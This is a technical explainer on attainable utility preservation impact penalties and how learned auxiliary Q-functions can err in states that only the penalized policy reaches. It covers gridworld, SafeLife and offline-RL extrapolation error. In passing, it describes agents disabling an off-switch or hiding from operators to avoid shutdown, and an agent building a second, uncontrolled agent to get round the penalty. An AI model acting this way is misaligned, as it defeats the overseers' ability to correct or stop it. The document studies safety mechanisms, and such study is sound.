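# Errors of learned auxiliary Q-functions in states that only the penalized policy reaches

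## What is an auxiliary Q-function, and how does an impact penalty use it?

AI safety researchers subtract an impact penalty from an agent's reward to discourage the agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. One such penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures impact by how much the agent's ability to pursue goals other than its own changes. An auxiliary Q-function estimates that ability for one of those goals. Agents usually learn these estimates from experience, which covers only some of the situations they may later enter. In other situations the estimates can be wrong, which makes the penalty wrong too.

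### The reinforcement learning behind it

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards to make a sequence of decisions. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a machine that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to forbid it. Suppose the machine is a household robot carrying a cup to the kitchen table, and the card is on the floor in its path.

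A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot, the cup and the card are. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as stepping forward, gripping or waiting. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action, for example 1 when the cup lands on the table and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

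Agents generally give less weight to rewards that come later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. The return is the discounted sum of all future rewards.

A Q-function gives the expected return for taking action *a* in state *s* and then following some policy. The optimal Q-function, written Q\*, assumes the best possible behavior after that first action. The optimal Q-value of stepping forward is 1 if that step puts the cup on the table, and 0.9 if the robot needs one more step. The optimal values satisfy a recursive equation (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*) in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state.

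Q-learning turns that equation into a learning rule. After each step from *s* to a new state *s′* with reward *r*, the agent shifts its estimate by a fraction α of the remaining error:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

With α = 1, the robot's first success sets the value of the last step to 1. A later trip raises the step before it to 0.9, and another trip raises the one before that to 0.81. Each estimate moves toward a target that contains another estimate, which is called bootstrapping. The data can come from any policy, including a random one, but they must cover the state-action pairs. Murphy states that the estimates in a Q-function stored as a table converge to Q\* if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks properly. The entry for a pair that the agent never tries keeps its starting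 value.

A real kitchen has too many possible arrangements to list in a table. Function approximation replaces the table with an adjustable function, usually a neural network, that takes a description of the state and returns Q-values. Training fits the network to the states in the data, but the network returns Q-values for any state, including those unlike any in the data.

An auxiliary Q-function is an ordinary Q-function for a different reward. The designer picks an auxiliary reward function that is not part of the task and is used only to measure what the agent could still achieve. For the robot, this reward might be one point for every step on which the card lies in the open. The auxiliary Q-value of an action is the return the robot would get by taking that action and then doing whatever best keeps the card in the open, even if it never actually behaves that way.

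### Why penalize a change in ability?

Designers can easily reward an agent for a task, but they can't write a separate penalty for every bad side effect its actions might have. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, treat this as a version of the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about stating what an action does not change. Forbidding all change doesn't work either, because some tasks require it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast a robot that breaks a vase on its shortest route with one that breaks eggs for an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, but the first robot can complete its task without breaking the vase. A penalty weighed against the task reward can be large enough to outweigh the few steps saved by breaking the vase, but small enough that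 making the omelette is still worthwhile.

AUP grew out of the idea that designers will get the reward wrong and then correct it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes specification as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, watch how the agent behaves, and supply a better one. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm, but one that wrecks expensive equipment does a lot, because correcting the reward function afterward doesn't restore the equipment.

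Nobody can write down the correct reward function in advance, so AUP tries to preserve the agent's ability to optimize it by preserving the agent's ability to pursue a handful of arbitrary goals. This can work because side effects often interfere with many goals at once. Broken equipment, for example, gets in the way of every goal that involves the equipment. An agent that stays able to pursue the arbitrary goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the right one. This assumes that the goals are correlated, which is a fairly strong assumption because the auxiliary reward functions in *Conservative Agency* were random numbers assigned to states. The agents in those small grid worlds nevertheless avoided most of the side effects tested.

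The penalty also gives an agent a reason not to amass power. An agent that gathers resources or disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so its auxiliary Q-values rise, which raises the penalty. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, count this as an added benefit of the approach, but they also report a way around it. The penalty tracks what the agent itself can achieve, so the agent might build a second agent, outside its own control, whose growing power does not change the first agent's Q-values.

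*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which deals with machines that protect a person in their care, raises a related objection. It points out that the options AUP preserves are the agent's own, so harm to a bystander counts only to the extent that it changes what the agent could do next. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that the size of an impact is a poor guide to how bad it is. In their example, a chemical plant's controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it may release a small amount of toxic waste rather than a larger amount of harmless gas. These objections would apply even if every Q-value were exact.

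### The AUP reward

Let $R$ be the task reward, $R_1, \dots, R_n$ the auxiliary reward functions, and ∅ the no-op, the action of doing nothing. The agent maximizes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

The average after λ is the AUP penalty. The coefficient λ, zero or larger, sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task.

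In the kitchen there is one auxiliary reward, a point per step while the card lies in the open. If the robot waits, the card stays where it is and the discounted return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the robot kicks the card under the fridge, it gets no points until it retrieves the card, and nine steps without a point reduce the return to about 4. So Q(s, ∅) = 10 and Q(s, kick) = 4, the absolute difference is 6, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty for the kick is 0.6. Walking around the card leaves the auxiliary value at 10 and delays the cup's single point by perhaps two steps, which loses at most 0.19, so the detour is better than the kick. If the card slid somewhere the robot could never reach, Q(s, kick) would be 0 and the penalty would rise to 1.0, equal to the reward for the whole task.

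The gap between 0.6 and 1.0 reflects a general property. Turner and colleagues prove a bound for auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1. If the agent can get with certainty from one state to another and back, in at most *k* steps each way, the optimal value of any such reward differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and one step each way, the bound is 1, while the values themselves can be as high as 100. The penalty is therefore small for moving a crate that the agent can easily move back, but it can be large for wedging the crate in a corner.

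The penalty uses the absolute value of the change in each auxiliary Q-value, so it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues use shutdown to justify penalizing gains, even though a designer would hardly mind an agent that became better at the right goal. Suppose that doing nothing would let the operators switch the agent off. A switched-off agent earns no auxiliary reward, so Q(s, ∅) is low, and hiding from the operators raises the auxiliary values well above it. The absolute value penalizes hiding, while a penalty on losses alone would not. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, penalizes only losses by averaging the reductions in how easily the agent can reach each state. They treat the choice between losses and absolute change as separable from the rest of the design, so either measure could use either rule.

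**The comparison with the no-op.** If an impact penalty measures change from the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, such an agent takes a dish of sushi off a restaurant's conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. If the penalty instead measures change from the world as it would be had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt has an incentive to collect the reward and then put the vase back to break, as it would have done without the rescue. AUP compares the chosen action at each step with doing nothing at that step (the no-op). It penalizes an effect once, when the agent causes it, and the penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

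This choice can make the penalty understate slow effects. Take an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running, and an off-switch that will end the run unless the agent disables it within two steps. Disabling it now has the value 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing now has the value γ/(1 − γ), because the Q-function assumes the best behavior afterwards, which means disabling the switch one step later. At γ = 0.996 those values are 250 and 249, so the penalty is based on a difference of 1, although 250 is at stake. To address this, Turner and colleagues use a model of the environment to simulate both options, each followed by several steps of inaction, and then compare the Q-values. Doing nothing also has to be safe, and Lindner and colleagues observe that for an agent driving a car on a highway it probably means a crash.

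**The optional divisor.** Doubling an auxiliary reward changes nothing about how best to pursue it, yet doubles every difference in the penalty. *Conservative Agency* therefore divides the sum of absolute differences by SCALE(s), which in its usual form is the sum of the no-op Q-values in the current state:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

For the kick, this gives 6/10, and with λ = 0.1 the weighted penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.06. Before weighting, the penalty now measures the share of the agent's auxiliary ability that an action gains or loses. An action that removes all of it therefore has a weighted penalty of exactly λ, whatever the units. The divisor must stay above zero. Positive auxiliary rewards guarantee this when the Q-values are exact. Alternatively, the designer can divide by the penalty of some mild reference action.

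Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. The agent kicks the card if λ is too small and stands still if it is too large. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may go straight from an inert agent to an unsafe one.

### Exact values and learned stand-ins

The argument for AUP concerns what an agent can really achieve, and so it concerns Q\*. Turner and colleagues write their 2020 definition with optimal Q-functions and then note that in practice each learned one is a "stand-in for the optimal Q-function". How far the penalty can drift from its definition follows from the formula. For each auxiliary reward, the error in the absolute difference is at most the error in the value of the chosen action plus the error in the value of the no-op:

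$$\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,a)\big| + \big|Q_i(s,\varnothing) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Both errors are specific to the agent's current state, so high accuracy on average, or in the states that made up the training data, does not limit them.

*Conservative Agency* proves that the learned penalty converges to the exact one. The proof relies on auxiliary Q-values that are close to optimal at every state and action, which it gets by assuming a finite table and unlimited exploration. Neither assumption holds for a neural network in a world with billions of states, such as the game in the 2020 experiments. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds a variant of AUP into an agent meant to accept correction and shutdown, and bounds the probability that the agent fails in a single round when its utilities are learned. The bound rests on a similar premise, that the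 error is capped across all possible histories, and Nayebi names data coverage and generalization as the remaining challenge.

The penalized policy, which maximizes $R_{\text{AUP}}$, pursues a different reward from the policy that gathered the auxiliary data, so it can reach a novel state, meaning one that is neither in those data nor close to anything in them. In a novel state, the exact Q-values still measure what the agent could achieve, but the learned Q-values are network outputs that no training example has corrected. The penalty is nevertheless the difference between these learned values.

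## Which states were the auxiliary Q-functions trained on in the published experiments?

A penalized agent may reach states that its auxiliary Q-functions were not trained on, depending on which policy gathered the training data and when training stopped. In the first AUP experiments, the penalized agent gathered the data itself, and its auxiliary Q-functions kept learning from the states it entered. In experiments a year later, in a much larger game, a separate policy gathered all the data, and the auxiliary network stopped learning before the penalized policy began acting.

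### The gridworlds: one agent, one stream of data

Turner and colleagues ran the *Conservative Agency* experiments in five small grid worlds. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. In four of the worlds, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell. Each of these has one side effect to avoid: permanently pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling an off-switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to a human. In the fifth world, the reward is for rescuing a vase before it reaches the end of a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting the vase back on the belt afterward.

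Each trial had its own 30 auxiliary reward functions, each assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. The algorithm kept a table of Q-values for each function. The agent moved at random for the first 4,000 episodes. For the last 2,000, it chose the action with the highest penalized value on about four steps in five and a random action on the rest. After every step, the algorithm applied the Q-learning update to all 30 auxiliary tables and to the table for the AUP reward.

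Q-learning can learn from data collected by any policy, so one stream of experience can train all 31 tables, and these experiments needed no separate auxiliary policy. Any state that the agent entered while following its penalized values became part of the auxiliary data on the same step, and the next visit could correct a wrong entry there.

The worlds were also tiny. With dozens of states and five actions, each table had a few hundred entries. Training ran for 6,000 episodes of up to 20 steps, which allowed as many as 120,000 updates. The average entry could therefore get hundreds of updates, although a random walk visits cells near the start more often.

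Even so, the learned values weren't always good enough. In the crate world, the agent did best with γ near 0.996 and got worse as γ approached 1. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of samples needed to learn the auxiliary Q-values. Distant rewards count for more as γ rises, and each update carries information about them back by only one step. The researchers did not compare the learned tables with exact ones, which can be computed for worlds of this size.

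Most of the other agents in the comparison were planners that searched nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. All of them except relative reachability took their auxiliary Q-values from the learning agent's tables. At the end of each simulated run of no-ops, a planner looked up the auxiliary values of the state it had reached. These planners were the first AUP agents to rely on values that came from another agent's experience. In worlds this small, the learning agent had probably visited the states that the planners looked up.

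A check mark means that the agent achieved the best possible outcome in that world:

| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with no penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, learning without a model | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, planning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Planning AUP, change from the starting state | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Planning AUP, change from never having acted | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
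| Planning AUP, losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

Every failure in the table can be explained without errors in the Q-values. The learning agent disables the off-switch because its one-step comparison with the no-op understates slow effects, and it would disable it even with exact Q-values. It leaves the switch alone only when λ exceeds 1, but then it never reaches the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode and removes all auxiliary value, so the weighted penalty is λ and the net reward is 1 − λ. In the crate world, just five auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect.

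### What the convergence proof requires

*Conservative Agency* proves that both the penalty and the penalized Q-values converge. If exploration is unlimited and the learning rate shrinks as tabular Q-learning requires, every auxiliary Q-table comes arbitrarily close to the exact one. The proof then traces how the remaining error in the tables affects the penalty, the reward and the return.

Suppose there are *n* auxiliary rewards and every entry of every table is within ε/(2*n*) of its exact value. This proof treats the penalty as the sum, rather than the average, of *n* absolute differences, each of which includes the errors of two entries. The penalty's error is therefore below ε everywhere. With 30 auxiliary rewards, a summed penalty accurate to 0.6 requires entries accurate to 0.01.

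Division by SCALE can enlarge the error. If the penalty and SCALE are each within δ of their exact values, the AUP reward is off by at most

$$\frac{\lambda B\,\delta}{C\,(C-\delta)}$$

where B is the largest exact value of SCALE plus penalty, C is the smallest exact value of SCALE, and δ is smaller than C. One state with low auxiliary values makes C small, which loosens the bound for every state.

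Errors in the reward then accumulate over future time steps. To guarantee penalized Q-values within ε of their exact values, the proof requires an AUP reward within ε(1 − γ)/2 of its exact value. With γ = 0.996 and ε = 0.1, the reward must be accurate to within 0.0002.

All of these conditions apply to the worst state-action pair, even if the finished policy never chooses it. Such pairs matter because an agent uses a state's value to learn to avoid that state. If the auxiliary values in a rarely visited state are wrong, the AUP reward there is wrong too, and bootstrapping spreads the error to the states that lead to it. The theorem therefore requires small errors in all states, not just those along the agent's usual route.

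The experiments did not exactly meet the theorem's conditions, because they stopped after 6,000 episodes and kept the learning rate at 1 throughout. A rate of 1 does little harm when moves have predictable results, because there is no noise to average out. But the theorem gives no speed of convergence, so we can't use it to determine how accurate the tables were when training ended.

### SafeLife: a separate policy gathers the data

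In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues extended AUP to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. The agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy a living cell next to it, or do nothing. At each step it observes the 25 by 25 cells centered on itself.

The published experiments used four tasks. In append-still-easy, the agent earns reward for keeping gray cells alive on blue tiles. Append-still is the same task with more green cells, and append-spawn adds spawners that create yellow cells at random. In prune-still-easy, the agent earns reward for removing red cells. An exit opens once the agent has built or removed enough.

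The levels contain scattered, fragile green patterns that don't affect the task reward. The side-effect score, which the agent never receives, measures how far the green cells at the end of an episode are from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern adds about 4 points.

A SafeLife level has billions of states, which rules out the gridworld recipe of assigning each state its own random reward, because no network could learn the matching Q-function from a practical amount of data. Turner and colleagues needed an auxiliary reward with some structure, and they got it from an autoencoder, a network that compresses a game screen and then reconstructs the screen from the compressed version. Theirs compressed each screen to a single number, and that number served as the auxiliary reward. Training went through three phases, usually on a set of eight levels:

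| Steps | Policy choosing the actions | What the training changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Uniformly random | The encoder that defines the auxiliary reward |
| 1 million | An auxiliary policy pursuing that reward | The auxiliary policy and its Q-network |
| 3.9 million | A new, penalized policy | The penalized policy only |

The encoder was trained on random steps divided equally among the levels, or 12,500 per level when there were eight levels. This phase did not produce any Q-values.

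Turner and colleagues then trained a policy to collect as much auxiliary reward as it could. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that repeatedly runs the current policy and makes the actions that did better than expected more likely. They changed PPO's value function, which normally predicts returns from states, into the auxiliary Q-function, which predicts returns from actions. This Q-function was therefore trained on the states the policy reached while learning to increase the encoder's output.

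PPO normally fits its value function to the returns of the policy being trained. If the modified version did the same, the Q-network approximated Q\* only to the extent that the auxiliary policy had become good at its own goal.

**The penalized policy.** A new PPO agent then trained on the AUP reward while the Q-network stayed fixed. The penalty weight λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent could first learn the task and only later feel the full penalty. With a heavy penalty from the start, it would not have had time to adapt and would have settled on doing nothing. (The printed pseudocode wraps the last two phases in an outer loop, which read literally would alternate them, but the text of the paper is clear that the network was fixed.)

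Only the encoder was trained on uniformly random exploration. In their online account, Turner and colleagues describe the second step as training the agent to optimize the encoder's output while the Q-network learns to predict the values of different actions. Summaries of this experiment often say that the Q-network learned from random exploration. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers, for instance, doubted that it would be practical elsewhere to train a penalty with a long period of random exploration. The confusion is understandable because the paper describes the auxiliary reward function as the product of uniformly random exploration.

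The correction matters for coverage because random play spreads data thinly over the reachable states, whereas a policy trained to maximize one number concentrates its data where that number is high. The auxiliary policy was also rewarded less for varying its behavior than the penalized policy was, since PPO's optional bonus for unpredictable actions had a weight of 0.01 for the auxiliary policy and 0.1 for the penalized one.

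### Where the auxiliary policy had little reason to go

The two policies started in the same levels, so they shared many early states. An untrained PPO policy also acts almost at random, so the first part of the auxiliary data must have included somewhat varied states. The states the two policies visit should differ more as the penalized agent progresses through its task.

In the append tasks, a competent agent spends much of its time beside rows of gray cells it has built on the blue tiles. In prune-still-easy, it ends up on a board cleared of red cells. The auxiliary policy received no reward for building or clearing, so it would have produced such boards only by accident or if they happened to raise the encoder's output. It also had no reason to open the exit. If the encoder's output was mostly positive, the policy had a reason to avoid an open exit, because leaving the level ends the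 auxiliary reward as well as the task reward.

States with completed or half-completed tasks are thus the most likely novel states, and a successful penalized agent can hardly avoid them. In append-spawn, the auxiliary data were somewhat broader because the encoder and the Q-network trained on both append-still-easy and append-spawn levels, but the auxiliary policy was still not rewarded for completing either task.

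The encoder had also trained on few, if any, finished boards, but that doesn't make the auxiliary reward wrong on those boards, because any fixed function of the screen is a legitimate auxiliary reward. The Q-network's output can be wrong there because it is a prediction of future reward.

### What the agents did

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with plain PPO, which pursued only the task reward. They also tested a variant that replaces the encoder with a random projection, a fixed random weighting of the pixels in a shrunken screen. This variant skips the random-exploration phase. An auxiliary policy trains the Q-network for 1 million steps, and the penalized policy then trains for 4 million.

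| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's task reward, relative to PPO | Random-projection variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher from step 2.8 million | Less reward than AUP, more side effects |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About equal | Same as PPO on both |
| append-still | 63% | Lower | Slightly worse than AUP on both |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | 52% of PPO's side effects, same reward as AUP |

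Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on append-still-easy alone, so the other three rows are a fairer test. They generally averaged each row over four sets of levels, with five training runs on each set. Results varied a good deal between sets of levels. Turner and colleagues list this as an open question, along with why AUP did so much better on append-spawn than on prune-still-easy, which looks simpler.

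A cruder baseline penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its initial value. In the three tasks without spawners, this penalty is almost the same as the side-effect score, and it kept side effects low but reduced task reward. In append-spawn, where the board changes by itself, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward. On every task, the agent earned more reward with AUP than with this baseline.

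The results for the random projection are harder to interpret. The paper is inconsistent about how this variant did on append-spawn, first listing it among the conditions that did extremely poorly and later giving the good figures in the table. The variant's listed penalty weight is also 0.001, a hundredth of AUP's final weight. That might explain why it behaved like plain PPO on prune-still-easy, although the two auxiliary rewards may also have been on different scales.

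### The sweeps

On append-still-easy, Turner and colleagues varied one or two settings at a time, using three sets of levels and five training runs on each set. The default settings kept 98% of PPO's reward with just over half of its side effects, clearly more than the 27.8% in the main comparison.

The experiments used 8, 16 or 32 training levels, or a new random level in every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but at each setting even the worst AUP configuration caused fewer side effects than PPO. With a new level in every episode and a 16-dimensional encoder, AUP still reduced side effects considerably without losing reward.

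This is the best evidence in the paper that a frozen auxiliary network can be useful outside its training data, since the penalized agent was playing levels that the auxiliary policy had almost certainly never played. But the levels all came from one random generator, with the same rules and kinds of cells.

Turner and colleagues compressed each screen to 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. With more than one number, the auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of them. For most numbers of levels, larger encodings went with more side effects. The researchers found that auxiliary policies made slower progress on the higher-dimensional rewards and presumed that the Q-functions were worse. This is the closest the paper comes to connecting side effects with errors in the auxiliary values. The evidence is indirect, because progress on the auxiliary reward measures how well the policy learned, not how accurate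 the Q-network was. A reviewer objected that the design cannot separate the effect of a larger encoding from that of a poorly fitted Q-function.

When each screen was represented by a single number, task reward fell as levels were added. Turner and colleagues speculate that a single number holds too little information to tell so many levels apart, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and the penalty less meaningful.

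The researchers tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 auxiliary rewards. One worked well, but four and eight worked badly, which surprised them because more auxiliary rewards had helped in the gridworlds. They suggest that better tools for interpreting the Q-networks would help explain this result.

This sweep kept the default encoder, which outputs one number, so the auxiliary reward was the encoder's output. Unless Turner and colleagues trained several encoders, which they don't mention, the eight auxiliary rewards were copies of a single reward, at most rescaled. With exact Q-values, eight copies would give the same penalty as one, apart from a constant factor. The worse results would then have to come from that factor, from chance, or from differences between the eight separately trained networks. Only those differences would be an effect of errors in the learned Q-values, and the published figures don't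 show which explanation is right.

**Penalty weight.** With a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

### What these results can show about novel states

Nobody told the agent about green cells, yet on two of the four tasks it caused well under half of PPO's side effects. A penalty that was noise everywhere would be unlikely to produce this result, so the learned differences must have carried real information in at least some of the states where green patterns were at risk.

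The results can't show which states lacked that information, because a side-effect score covers a whole episode. An agent that acts cautiously near the start can score well even if its penalty is meaningless on a finished board. The weak result on prune-still-easy is consistent with poor auxiliary values on boards cleared of red cells, but it is equally consistent with other explanations.

Part of the benefit may also not have depended on accurate values, since even an arbitrary penalty on acting can reduce damage by making the agent do less. Episode lengths give mixed evidence. In append-spawn, AUP's episodes were about two thirds as long as PPO's, which doesn't suggest hesitation. In append-still, they averaged about 780 steps, compared with PPO's 472. Turner and colleagues also raise the possibility that the penalty acted as a shaping reward, a supplement that happens to speed up learning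 of the task. A control with an untrained Q-network would have helped separate these effects, but none of the five conditions used one. Even the random-projection variant trained its Q-network for a million steps.

Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on the same levels used for training. In the main comparison, an agent could therefore reach new states only through its actions within a familiar level, so the comparison provides little evidence about unfamiliar levels.

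The published experiments report no error for the auxiliary Q-values on states that the penalized policy visited. Measuring it would have taken fairly little compute. One could record such states, let the auxiliary policy take over from each, and compare the discounted auxiliary reward it collects with the network's prediction. The experiments used γ = 0.97, so 150 steps would capture about 99% of the total discount weight. This would measure error relative to the auxiliary policy's own return, not the optimal return, but a large gap would still have been informative.

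For future work, Turner and colleagues propose training the auxiliary Q-functions and the penalized policy at the same time. This requires off-policy learning, in which the auxiliary Q-functions learn from data that a different policy gathers. Their stated motive is to save the resources that separate training takes, not to reduce error in novel states. But simultaneous training would also put the penalized agent's own states in the auxiliary data, as was the case for the gridworld agents. They also suggest directly learning the difference between an action's value and the no-op's value.

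### Later implementations

*Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, by the developer udeepam, ports AUP to Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. It keeps the frozen design, with one script that trains an auxiliary Q-function and saves it, and another that loads the saved function and trains the penalized agent. The documentation reports no results or measurements of the Q-values.

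*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a 2020 paper led by Krakovna, uses a reward instead of a penalty, based on what the agent could still earn on possible future tasks. One network takes a state and a goal as input and estimates the values for many goal states at once. The agent learns the auxiliary reward as it learns about its environment, so no other policy gathers data in a separate stage. Because all goals share the network, the estimate for a goal the agent has rarely reached depends on what the network learned from other goals.

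Among recent papers, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the design most similar to the gridworld one. Its agent moves through a 7-by-5 grid with breakable vats, some of which have a person trapped inside. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. Like the 2019 agents, it has 30 random auxiliary rewards, and it updates all 30 Q-functions after each of its own steps. It acts at random for the first 500 of 10,000 episodes, and then the share of random actions falls steadily to 1%.

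Tong and colleagues changed the update rule so that a Q-value can rise but never fall:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow \max\big[\,Q_i(s,a),\; R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')\,\big]$$

In a deterministic environment, values that start at zero rise toward the exact values and can't exceed them. Where outcomes vary, the rule would keep the highest result an action ever had, and more data could never correct the overestimate. The penalty counts only losses of auxiliary value.

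A further term, meant to produce empathy, applies the same Q-functions to the other person's situation as if the agent were in it. This works only if the training data include that situation. They do, because an agent that walks into a vat during random exploration stays trapped until the episode ends.

In the simplest world, where nobody is trapped, 99.5% of the vats survived with the penalty and 3.8% without it. With both extra terms, the agent rescued the trapped person in at least 99.5% of episodes in each of the four worlds that had one. Tong and colleagues did not measure the error of the Q-functions.

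The auxiliary Q-functions kept learning while the policy trained, but the agent still used some outdated values. The algorithm computes the penalty at each step and stores the total reward in a replay buffer of up to 100,000 steps, from which the policy keeps training. Penalties based on early, poor Q-values therefore stay in use until newer steps replace them, even after the Q-functions have improved.

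Designers can avoid learned-value error entirely by computing the auxiliary values from a known model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does this for an AUP agent in a small grid world. The method doesn't work in settings too large or too poorly understood to model, which are the ones AUP's designers had in mind. Turner imagines training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and then giving the Q-functions from those tasks to an AUP agent with a more ambitious task. The auxiliary values would then come entirely from earlier training, and the more ambitious task would make the agent more likely to reach states that the earlier tasks didn't cover.

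Schimpf and Fluri, who studied side-effect penalties at the AI Safety Camp research program, argue that auxiliary Q-values learned in a development environment may not carry over to the real world, but that if the agent learns them in the real world, nothing prevents side effects until it has finished learning. They ran no experiments to test this. The published designs illustrate both options. The SafeLife network was frozen before the penalized policy began, while Tong and colleagues' agent spent its first 500 episodes smashing vats at random.

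## What is extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning?

In the SafeLife experiments, one policy gathered the data for the auxiliary Q-network, and a different policy then relied on the network's output. Offline reinforcement learning poses a similar problem. An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset, called a batch, and can't try out actions while it learns. This is useful when new experience is expensive or dangerous to collect.

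Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed that standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms can fail badly when trained offline, even with plenty of good data. They traced the failure to unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs missing from the data, and named the problem extrapolation error.

### Where the error comes from

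Q-learning's target for a recorded step includes the value of the best action in the next state. The batch contains that next state because the data collector reached it. It may not contain the best action, because the maximum covers every available action, including those nobody tried in that state. For an untried action, the target includes whatever value the network outputs. Fujimoto and colleagues define extrapolation error as the error from a mismatch between the dataset and the state-action pairs that the current policy would visit, and they list three causes.

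The simplest cause of extrapolation error is absent data. If the batch has nothing close to a state-action pair, the value estimate for that pair can be arbitrarily bad. This may have happened in SafeLife with boards cleared of red cells.

Another cause is a batch that misrepresents how often an action leads to each outcome. Suppose that when the household robot kicks the credit card, the card slides under the fridge half the time. As before, the auxiliary return is 10 if the card stays in the open and about 4 if it doesn't, so a kick is worth about 7. If the batch holds three kicks and the card stayed in the open each time, which happens one time in eight, Q-learning will value a kick at 10, no matter how many passes it makes over those three records.

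The last cause is a mismatch in training weights. The training loss is an average over the batch, so the network fits common pairs best. If 1% of the records come from beside the fridge, large errors there barely affect the loss, even if the new policy will spend most of its time there. Giving those records more weight can help, but only if they exist. Kim and Lee (2026) also note in *Frictional Q-Learning* that reweighting in current methods cannot reconstruct pairs missing from the data.

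### How one unseen action distorts the values of seen ones

An appendix to the 2019 paper describes a world with two states, left and right, and two actions, going left and going right. The agent receives a reward of 1 for going right from the left state and 0 for anything else. The best policy alternates between the two states, and the batch contains one transition in each direction. With γ = 0.9, going right from the left state has a value of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Going left from the right state has a value of 0.9 times that, or about 4.74.

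The batch has no record of the agent going right from the right state, where it would stay and earn nothing. Fujimoto and colleagues apply a kernel method, which estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded uses of that action in similar states. The only recorded use of going right earned a reward, so the method assigns 5.26 to going right in the right state too. This is more than the 4.74 for going left, so the agent keeps going right and never earns another reward.

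The kernel method at least values the two recorded pairs correctly, because its targets include only recorded actions. In Q-learning with a network, the targets can also include unrecorded actions. Suppose the network always gives the unrecorded action the same value as going right from the left state. The target for that recorded action is then 1 + 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 5.74. Moving toward this target raises both values, so the next target is 6.16, and the estimate climbs until it reaches 10. The estimate for going left from the right state also rises, from 4.74 to 9. Both estimates are then nearly twice the true values, although every record in the batch is accurate.

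If the network gives the unrecorded action 1.2 times the value of the recorded one, each target is 1 plus 1.08 times the current estimate, so the estimate grows forever. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that deep Q-learning can produce unbounded values in this way.

These examples start with an estimate that is too high, but Q-learning can overestimate even when the errors average zero. Suppose two actions are each worth 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6, so each is right on average. But the larger of the two is 6 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 5.5. With ten such actions, it averages almost 6. Bootstrapping adds up the excess over later states. If every later state contributes an extra 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the estimate is too high by 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5.

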